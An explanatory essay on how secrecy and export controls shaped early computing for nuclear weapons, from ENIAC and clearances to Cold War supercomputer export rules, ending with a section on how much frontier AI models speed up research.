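News of ENIAC also reached the Soviet Union. Lotysz writes in *Computer secrets leaked via the... radio?* that the engineer Bashir Rameyev heard about the machine in 1947 on the BBC, which was illegal to listen to there. Rameyev later built STRELA, the first large Soviet computer.

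Rameyev learned from a radio broadcast that somebody had built a computer, though he could not have learned from it how to build one. The news may have helped him persuade others that it was worth trying. Greater secrecy about ENIAC might have delayed him, but probably not by much, since British engineers had working computers of their own by 1949.

### Getting time on a machine

An open design was little help to someone who needed an answer quickly, because there were very few computers and government agencies had priority on most of them. The first three UNIVACs went to the Census Bureau, the Air Force and the Army Map Service, and the next two to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *An Interview with Tom Wilder*.

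Even von Neumann had to go through official channels to get time on ENIAC. In February 1948 he wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, asking him to request it formally. He advised Bradbury to stress how much the laboratory appreciated the Army's courtesies, because this would help Colonel Simon of the Ballistic Research Laboratory "politically". Staff on both sides had already settled the terms informally. Bradbury sent the request, with the suggested praise, to the Army's Office of the Chief of Ordnance. This procedure determined which agency got the machine and when, but it did little to protect secrets.

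The SSEC, IBM's large computer in Manhattan, was an odd place for secret work. According to da Cruz (2003), it ran from January 1948 to July 1952 in a room that people could see into from the pavement. IBM also gave tours. In spring 1949, a visitor named John Backus told his guide he was looking for a job, and IBM hired him to work on the machine. He later led the development of FORTRAN, one of the first widely used programming languages.

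Los Alamos ran Hippo, its detailed simulation of a fission explosion, on the SSEC in 1950. Passers-by would have seen lights, switches and rolls of paper tape, but could not have learned from them what the numbers meant. The people inside were a greater risk because IBM's staff helped prepare the problem, so at least some of them must have handled the program. It is unclear how the company kept the tapes and printouts away from its other employees.

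The physicist Kenneth Ford, then a graduate student in John Wheeler's group at Princeton, used a smaller IBM machine in New York. According to Physics and History's *The New Super* (2020), Wheeler had obtained permission for him to use it outside office hours, so Ford took the train to New York in the evening and brought the results home the next morning. In *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations* (2015), Ford wrote that he later watched over the final calculations for the Mike test on SEAC, "night after night for several months on the graveyard shift".

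Snyder, in *Earliest Applications of the Computer at NSA*, describes how a predecessor of the National Security Agency rented SEAC in 1950, at $24 an hour, to produce number grids for a Navy call-sign system. His team could use the machine only after midnight or on Sunday afternoons because the Bureau's engineers and programmers took the better hours, not because the work was secret. Colleagues who had never seen an electronic computer came along to watch.

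Ford's night shifts also qualify Mark's statement that hydrogen bomb calculations kept SEAC busy almost full-time for part of 1952. SEAC ran day and night in its early years for mathematicians from many institutions, according to NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards*. Los Alamos may have had other hours besides Ford's, but it shared the machine with people who did not work on weapons. NIST's history mentions the weapons work in one short sentence, about a major calculation that "dealt with nuclear energy".

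### Clearances and Restricted Data

Los Alamos had relied on vetting people since the war, and this sometimes hindered its work. When the laboratory's first IBM punched-card machines arrived, the Army had not yet cleared the man who was supposed to install them, so Richard Feynman and two other theorists unpacked the crates and tried to assemble the machines from the wiring diagrams.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime practice into law. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. This data was secret as soon as anybody thought of it or wrote it down, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. It stayed secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

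Before anyone could see such data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate their character, associations and loyalty. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, explains that a person with a clearance also needed a reason to know the particular information, a rule known as "need to know".

These checks were for trustworthiness, not qualifications. Klara von Neumann had almost no formal training in mathematics, but she repeatedly signed for classified papers, in triplicate. She once signed for cross-section data handed to her by her husband. These data were the measured probabilities that a particle will be absorbed, be scattered or cause fission in a material. During the 1948 runs, the numbers were set on the switches of one of ENIAC's function tables, in an Army building. Anyone who could read the switches and knew what they represented would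 have had the most sensitive part of the calculation.

Even a correct program could give a wrong answer if its data were inaccurate. In the earlier example of particles crossing a wall, suppose the wall is one metre thick and absorbs a particle in 50% of collisions. After the other collisions, the particle is equally likely to carry on or turn back. About one particle in 1,200 gets through. Somebody with the right program who guesses 40% instead will get one in 590, which is wrong by a factor of two, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. Experimenters could measure the right figure, but for nuclear materials they needed scarce samples and special equipment.

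Restricted Data has no expiry date, which has led to some strange disputes. In 2015 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, objected that Ford's memoir of the hydrogen bomb project contained Restricted Data. Ford replied that he had taken all his technical information from public sources, much of it from people who had held clearances, and he published the book anyway. The National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) gives his side. In another case, recounted by FAS, a Los Alamos librarian could not release a thirty-year-old history of the laboratory's early computers because of a general ban on providing technical reports, though a copy was soon online.

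### How the secrets got out

Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy, attended the April 1946 conference at Los Alamos that reviewed ENIAC's results on the Super. His colleagues trusted him and told him what they had concluded, so he did not need access to the machine, the program or the punched cards.

Fuchs's leak may have been of little use to the Soviet Union, since it concerned a hydrogen bomb concept that Los Alamos later abandoned. Hans Bethe argued in a 1952 memorandum that the information would not by itself have given the Soviet Union a straightforward way to develop the bomb. Bethe was also defending the pace of the American programme, and Edward Teller disputed much of what he wrote.

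The Soviet Union learned more about fission. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a collection of passages from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes the physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined a Soviet atomic intelligence department after the war. He found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American ones. The reports described experiments that measured nuclear reactions, so spies had obtained data as well as conclusions. Such reports must have come mostly from people with authorized access.

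Clearance has this weakness because every person cleared is another person who could leak. As an invented example, if 1,000 people hold clearances and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing secrets on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Better vetting that halved each person's chance would lower this only to 39%. A "need to know" rule doesn't change these odds, but it limits how much each leak gives away. It did not limit Fuchs much, because theorists at his level needed to know a great deal.

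Most of the protection still came from controlling data and results through the people who handled them. The government had published the machine's existence, its engineers had taught the design, and the general methods were appearing in journals by 1949. The numbers and what they meant for a weapon remained secret. That secrecy worked fairly well against outsiders, as the Chinese researchers found when they searched old newspapers. The tip that reached France came from William Cook, another cleared insider. The controls probably delayed other countries' weapons programs, but it is hard to say by how much.

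### Selling the programs

Programs were harder to classify than measurements, because the same program could serve a bomb designer and a car manufacturer. The laboratories kept their weapons-design programs to themselves, and often much else. George Michael, who joined Livermore in 1953, writes in *An Oral and Pictorial History of Large Scale Scientific Computing* that hardly any of Livermore's original computing work appeared in technical journals. He calls the security reasons people gave for this "excuses".

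By the 1980s Congress wanted the laboratories to share unclassified work with industry but keep it from countries that might build nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy sold programs, usually called codes, through a software centre in Illinois. When GAO examined the system in 1988, about 870 codes were available to buyers in 57 "sensitive" countries, which included communist states and suspected weapons developers. Officials reviewed each order from those countries. As of that June, they had refused or were still considering 27 orders, including some from Iraq, Iran and Pakistan.

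The review missed many codes. Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, wrote about a hundred codes a year but sent the centre only 16 in 1987. Department officials said the laboratories submitted only finished codes with full instructions. However, foreign buyers sometimes got codes directly from laboratory staff, who did not have to record the requests.

Buyers also had to promise not to pass a code on without permission, but the department had no way to enforce the promise or to find out when someone broke it. Livermore's DYNA3D code calculates how objects deform under stress. Roughly 500 organizations, including carmakers and electric utilities, used it and a related code. GAO found that a seller in Japan had begun marketing DYNA3D with Livermore's own pictures, including one of an aircraft dropping a bomb.

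Even specialists found it hard to judge what was dangerous. After reading summaries of six unclassified reports, a classification official at Sandia told GAO that the reports could help a country's weapons programme. He changed his mind after reading the full reports.

MCNP, the particle-tracking program that Los Alamos released in 1983, grew out of work that began on ENIAC. It now goes only to approved users, a compromise between selling the code freely and keeping it secret. Most of these users want it for things like reactor safety, medical physics and radiation shielding. The approval process gives the distributor a record of who has a copy and a chance to refuse applicants, but it doesn't restrict access to the Monte Carlo method itself, which was public long before the program's release.

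## Did export controls on computers slow other nuclear programmes?

American engineers freely shared the design of the early computers, but by the 1960s the US government was stopping companies from selling some finished machines to foreign weapons laboratories, much as it now restricts exports of AI chips. These controls certainly caused expense and annoyance, but it is much less clear that they delayed a weapon. Some of the officials in charge of them had doubts at the time.

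### France and the Control Data 7600

France was an American ally, but it wanted nuclear forces outside NATO's control. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) barred government departments from helping France build warheads or delivery systems. The order also covered equipment sold by private companies. It applied to anything likely to assist the French by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs", and to anything that would mark the United States as a major supplier. A computer sale could therefore break the rule without speeding up the French programme, if it made the work cheaper or drew attention to America's role.

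Within months, officials had to decide on two computer sales and a French request for enriched uranium. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk urged approval of the uranium because the United States had promised it in a 1959 agreement and a refusal would cause "only minor technical inconvenience". No agreement covered the computers, and he thought the main question was whether blocking their sale would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering in trade. He found this hard to answer and made no recommendation.

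The United States refused to sell France some computers. Henry Fowler, the US Treasury Secretary, defended the restriction when he wrote to Michel Debré, the French finance minister. He cited American policy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose members promise not to take part in anyone's nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water. France had not signed the treaty and was still testing in the atmosphere. On Fowler's reading, selling a computer that helped to design a bomb might count as taking part in its test. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw "little basis" for this reading when they reviewed the policy for Henry Kissinger in 1975 (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*).

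By then the restriction had weakened. From April 1971, France had to give special assurances only for computers that could move more than 200 million bits of data per second, according to the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1971). The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records that in 1973 President Nixon offered President Pompidou direct help with the French nuclear programme at no "political price". But the 1964 memorandum remained in force.

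This left companies and officials with contradictory instructions. In 1974 IBM asked whether it could discuss a computer for French weapons work, and the US government advised against it. The same year Kissinger told the French that Washington would look sympathetically on a request for a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600. France ordered one through a French affiliate of Control Data, which applied for an export licence in July 1975. Officials in three agencies balked because their only written guidance still forbade the sale. IBM found out about the proposed sale and complained.

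Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed approving one large computer and letting the French choose the manufacturer. Kissinger rejected the proposal. In November a French official was still asking about the computer, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

By the following spring Kissinger was ready to allow the sale as an exception. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that refusing would offend the French and might discourage them from moving all their tests underground, as Washington wanted. The French could also try to make do by combining several less powerful American computers they already had. Refusing the licence would not stop them from developing their nuclear forces, he wrote, "though it may slow that process somewhat".

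Kissinger had a reason to play down the effect, because he hoped to use the sale to win French help with tighter rules on nuclear exports. President Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum, so it does not show whether a licence followed. The State Department's editors refer readers to Ford's talks with President Giscard d'Estaing that May.

By 1976, France had had a hydrogen bomb for almost eight years, so a refusal that year could only have slowed improvements. The earlier refusals are more likely to have caused a real delay, because computer time at Limeil was scarce in 1965. But according to Billaud and Journé, the laboratory then lacked both a workable design and government support for a hydrogen bomb.

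The refusals also helped prompt France to build up its own computer industry, which Washington had not intended. De Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul for this purpose in 1966. Another motive was that the American company General Electric had taken over much of Bull, the main French manufacturer, two years earlier. The government wanted the programme to run on commercial lines but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer, according to *Plan Calcul* (2022). The weapons designers still depended on American suppliers nine years after the plan began, when they requested the 7600.

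### How an MTOPS threshold worked

The United States and its allies also restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War. In 1984 the United States agreed on joint controls with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. By the 1990s the rules relied on a single number, MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures a machine's raw speed, but not how quickly it will run a particular program.

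A company needed a government licence to export a computer rated above a set threshold, measured in MTOPS. The threshold had to keep rising as ordinary computers got faster. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, reports that the government defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS until 1993, when it raised the figure to 2,000. Manufacturers of office workstations had pressed for the change because their new products were exceeding the old threshold.

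In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules again and sorted countries into four tiers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the system.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers |
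| 4 | Iran, Iraq | Sales essentially banned |

A company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian university in Beijing without a licence, but needed one to sell it to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The company itself had to work out which kind of customer it had. The government approved 395 licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997.

The administration based the change largely on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that it had commissioned from Stanford University. The study found that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

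### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, tried to buy American computers through official channels, but the US government refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM the export licences. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had several machines from the Californian company Silicon Graphics anyway. They were for Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Russian laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia.

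Press reports put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS, so the sale would have been legal if the buyer had been civilian. The customer had called itself the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics and said it wanted the machines for environmental science. The head of Silicon Graphics said his company had been naive. But the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, Johnston notes, and a Commerce Department directory for exporters listed it as a weapons design centre.

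In a second case, according to GAO, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

The Chinese cases were different because many of the sales needed no licence. A Commerce Department official told Congress in April 1997 that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. GAO counted 77 high-performance computers exported to China and 19 to India between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. It was unclear how the buyers used them.

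Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The government then had ten days to object. Officials also had to visit every such machine after delivery. A visit could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but staff at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it would be easy to hide what the computer was doing. Finding out would have taken experts and a search through the machine's data. China refused such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

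The short-lived notification rule ended on 20 March 2001, according to the *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Exporters still needed a licence if they knew that a buyer would use the computer for weapons of mass destruction.

### What a faster computer was worth to a weapons programme

The administration had relaxed the controls without asking how particular countries might use the computers. The Energy Department answered that question for nuclear weapons two and a half years later, in June 1998, and GAO's other *Export Controls* (1998) report summarizes the department's findings.

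| Programme | Likely benefit from faster computers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new nuclear state | Little | It could probably make only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate |
| India and Pakistan | More than before | Both had gained data from their tests of May 1998 |
| China | The greatest | Especially if a ban stopped all nuclear testing |
| Russia | Less than China | It had long experience of testing, though computers could add confidence in its existing weapons |

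The benefit of a faster computer depended on how complex the weapon was, and even more on whether the designers had good test data. This fits the French case, in which the 1966 tests showed that the simulations were sound. If designers have no test results, a faster computer may only give them the same wrong answer sooner. With a few results, they can correct the program and use it to explore designs they have not tested. A country that has carried out hundreds of tests has less to learn from simulation, unless it wants to change its weapons and can no longer test them.

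The Energy Department knew the subject well, because its laboratories designed American weapons. It was also spending heavily on supercomputers to maintain those weapons without testing, so it had some interest in stressing the value of supercomputers. That makes its finding about new nuclear states more convincing. If personal computers were enough to design a first bomb, a limit of 2,000 MTOPS could do little to prevent one.

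### Three conditions for a useful control

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the successor to the 1995 Stanford study, propose a test for any control on computers. It can work only if all of these are true:

1. Some problem of great importance to national security needs a very fast computer, and slower ones can solve it badly or not at all.
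2. Some country of concern has the scientific and military ability to pursue such work.
3. Something about these computers makes it possible to control them.

US agencies disagreed about whether military work needed such machines. The Commerce Department said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that many military tasks ran well enough on ordinary equipment. The Defense Department called fast computers an enabling technology for modern warfare. Both could be right about different tasks, but the controls needed a numerical threshold, and BIS later reported that the national security agencies saw no definitive line between militarily useful and harmless levels of computing power.

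The condition about ability causes a further difficulty, because the scientists who can best use a fast computer are often the ones best able to do without it. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), describes how Soviet users worked hard on better models and algorithms to make up for their weak machines. The Russian authors thought this had been very successful for high-priority work. One of them headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the other Russian weapons design laboratory, so he was in a position to know but was also judging his own field. Lev Landau's group had done much the same in the late 1940s.

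The biggest change was that computers became harder to control. Early supercomputers were large and rare, and they needed years of support from the manufacturer, so they were fairly easy to track. In the early 1990s there were just over 300 full-sized Cray supercomputers in the world. But manufacturers were selling about half a million workstations a year, and tens or hundreds of the latest microprocessors would fit in a suitcase.

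Any fixed threshold became outdated as computers got faster. If speeds double every 18 months, a type of computer that starts at 500 MTOPS reaches 2,000 in three years. BIS expected single chips to pass 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000, when a limit that once covered only special machines would also have covered ordinary office equipment.

Users could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a problem among them. IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray at Livermore. But a supercomputer needed more than hardware. Goodman, Levin and colleagues point out that Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on managing the resources of its parallel machines, and that the hardware was "all but useless" without its system software. They thought such software, especially its source code, was easier to control than the chips.

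Foreign suppliers undermined the controls less than the computer industry suggested. GAO found that American companies dominated the world market and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. Only one German company reported selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and it had sold only a few. China and India had built computers of roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, but with American technology. One Energy Department official said Russia had never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

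Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name a military use that strongly met all three conditions. Their study formed much of the basis for a further relaxation of the controls in 1999.

### The case against relaxing the rules

GAO strongly criticised how the administration had reached its decision. The 1995 study had given no data to support its claim that the computers were uncontrollable, and had not estimated what controlling them would cost. It had also not assessed what countries of concern could do with them, although this was part of its task. Its main author said the government did not collect the necessary information. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study described anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

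These were serious faults, but they do not show the study was wrong. GAO described the market of 1998, when foreign suppliers were still few, while the Stanford researchers were mainly worried about where technology was heading, and the speed of new chips soon proved them right. The evidence favoured GAO on secret upgrades. People feared that buyers would import computers below the limit and secretly upgrade them, but government agencies had no examples when GAO asked for them.

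A House select committee that investigated American technology in China was also critical. It estimated that China might have received about 600 American high-performance computers since 1996, and judged that China was using such computers in its nuclear weapons work. But the committee had little information about how China used them, and accepted that they were not necessary for designing warheads. It also thought that complete three-dimensional simulations would need at least a million MTOPS, a hundred times the speed of the fastest machines the United States had licensed for China.

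The critics' best argument was about the burden of proof. An exporter gains from each sale and often can't tell a civilian institute from a military one, as the Silicon Graphics case showed. The arms control campaigner Gary Milhollin called the new arrangement a "dishonor system" and pointed out that the public would probably never have heard of Mikhailov's computers if he had not boasted about them.

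### Delay, as distinct from cost

The drawbacks of the controls are fairly easy to find. France paid for a national computer programme partly because of them, and Soviet scientists spent years getting more out of poor machines. The controls also hurt American companies. The Council on Competitiveness, an industry-friendly group, put their losses at $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs, though exporters told GAO in 1998 that they had not lost sales in tier 3 countries to foreign rivals.

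Supporters of the controls cite India most directly as a case of delay. In 1990 the American company Cray applied to sell India a supercomputer. The review continued until the deal collapsed in 1993, by which time India had built its own supercomputer and was offering it for sale. Opponents of the controls called this a disaster for American business, but supporters replied that the wait had delayed India's covert work on nuclear weapons.

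Johnston reports this claim without evidence from inside the Indian programme, and the Energy Department's findings count against it. India tested one nuclear device in 1974 and no more until 1998, so in the early 1990s it had very little test data for a supercomputer to use. The lack of a Cray might have delayed more advanced designs, but political decisions about testing probably mattered more.

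A rough calculation shows how a large gap in computing speed can cause a small delay. Suppose export controls limit a country to computers one-tenth as fast as the best available, and speeds double every 18 months. The country will then get today's best speed in about five years. But if its slower computers have enough memory, its designers can run the same calculations now. A calculation that takes one day on the best computer takes ten days on theirs, so they lose nine days.

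The delay becomes serious when a programme needs many long calculations, each depending on the one before. A hundred of the one-day runs would take just over three months on the faster machine and nearly three years on the slower one. Designers could save time by simplifying the problem, or by testing a device instead of simulating it.

Controls on computers are most likely to delay a country's weapons work once it has stopped testing, because it can no longer rely on tests instead. China carried out its last nuclear test in July 1996, six months after the United States had made it easier to sell computers to China.

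## How much do frontier models speed up scientific research?

The computers described so far carried out calculations that people had planned, but a frontier model can also propose the plan. By late 2026, such models had enormously sped up some work whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics. The most thorough measurement of a whole research programme covered AI research at the company Anthropic, and found that progress was about twice as fast as before. There is little good evidence either way for biology, chemistry and other laboratory sciences.

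### From carrying out a plan to proposing one

In the neutron calculations of 1948, people chose the method, wrote the program and looked for the mistakes afterwards. ENIAC did the arithmetic.

A frontier model can take part in all of those steps. Companies often run it as an agent, with software that lets it operate a computer and see the results. Suppose a physicist asks an agent why a simulation is losing energy. The agent might list three possible causes, write a short program to test the first, run it, read the output and move on to the second. The physicist doesn't have to plan these steps or even know how to do them. But the agent can make a mistake at any step, including when it reports that it has found the cause.

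### Answers that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the timeline in his announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November.

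The proof builds on Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had already used to prove a similar statement in a different number system. It relies on polynomials that equal zero repeatedly at the same point, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate these repeated zeros with a long chain of constructions from another part of number theory. He guided the approach, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He also writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

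Alpöge released no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

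1. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and not a similar one.
4. Several separately written programs checked the logic of the whole proof and accepted it.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, but people had spent years building the language, the library and the checking programs that made this possible.

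AI extended what mathematicians could do here more than it sped them up. The result is hard to express as a speed-up because mathematicians had tried for 167 years, and nobody knows when they would have succeeded without AI.

*A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, with limited human guidance. People had expected the job to take years. If it had taken even two years, Claude would have been about 65 times faster. But Claude was translating a proof that people had already found, so it had their argument to follow.

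Some questions outside mathematics also have answers that are hard to find and easy to check. Standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects messages and digital signatures, rely on "seed" numbers that the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency of choosing them to create a secret weakness. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model took under half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. This origin makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible.

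An agency employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, which led people to look in the wrong place. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced Claude's result. Anyone can check a proposed generator and starting time by running the generator and seeing whether it produces the same numbers. Comparing half an hour with three years would exaggerate the speed-up, though, because nobody had worked on the puzzle full-time.

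Anthropic chose to announce these successes, so they show what its models can do but not how often they succeed.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, tries to measure this with a "time horizon". It first estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the chance is 50%. The curve has this form:

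chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and k is 1 (chosen for simplicity), the model completes about 80% of seven-hour tasks, half of 27-hour tasks and 20% of 108-hour tasks. A model with a long time horizon can therefore fail at short tasks.

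*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models can now handle tasks up to 27 hours long. That figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers.

Models do worse when a task needs judgement. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers. A computer can mark a proof or a program, but researchers may need years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

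OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how well the company's agents do the work that its own researchers give them. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

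These figures seem to conflict with METR's. The best models complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of tasks that take about three hours. The models differ, and both sets of times are estimates, but the kind of task probably matters more. METR has to write down everything a model needs to know and have a clear way to score the result. A researcher's request may depend on last week's meeting or on the quirks of the company's software. OpenAI's rates are probably the better guide to how much help a working scientist will get, although they come from the company itself and cover only AI research.

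The time an agent saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks, spends an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. At October's success rate of 46%, the agent saves 13.8 hours of work and checking takes 10 hours, for a net gain of 3.8 hours. At March's rate of 23%, the agent saves only 6.9 hours of work, for a net loss of 3.1 hours. If checking took only ten minutes per task, the researcher would have come out ahead in both months.

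### Does the research itself go faster?

An agent that saves hours on many tasks may still do little to speed up discovery. METR tried to measure the pace of discovery at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

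The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on the index since October 2025 with how fast they had improved before then. The last row of the table gives Google DeepMind's separate finding about its own models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
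| The same, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Google DeepMind, on its own index | No significant change |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Its main calculation puts the pace of research there at about 1.9 times the baseline. If the guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and other changes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the baseline. AI would then have made research about 1.6 times faster than it would otherwise have been.

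The evidence is better than a company's own claims but hard for outsiders to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers can examine the test scores, but these measure well-specified tasks, on which models improve most easily.

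The estimate was still higher than some well-informed people had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Von Neumann's forecasts for the Princeton computer, by contrast, had been too optimistic.

A simpler method is to ask the researchers, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its staff for an earlier risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence, because of problems with its sample and wording and because earlier METR research had found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

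Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was not significantly speeding up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One new model had scored above the trend, but the laboratory credited this to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

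Kavukcuoglu may have been describing changes too recent to show up in October's figures. But the October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on measurements and an interview gives only an impression. The same technology may also have made more difference at Anthropic, if its researchers rely more on agents or have organized their work around them.

All of these estimates are far below the growth in the amount of work agents do. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the organization would have been doing about four times as much work as its staff could do alone. Many agent-days must be worth less than a human day, or go to work that was not holding up progress.

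By the speed-up formula from the hydrogen bomb project, even an infinitely fast tool can double a project's pace only if it does at least half of the original work. Doubling the pace of work at Anthropic would therefore be a large change.

### Experiments in the physical world

Most of this evidence concerns work that scientists can do entirely on a computer. A biologist also has to grow cells, and a materials scientist has to make a sample and heat it until it fails. There are many stories of AI helping with research that includes lab work, but few measurements of how much it helps.

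OpenAI describes its published examples of scientists using GPT-5 as "curated illustrations", not a systematic sample. In a January 2026 announcement, the company's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, says that science is "entering a new acceleration phase" (OpenAI, 2026). His evidence is that more researchers are using the models and that results are starting to appear. Neither document compares researchers who used AI with similar researchers who did not.

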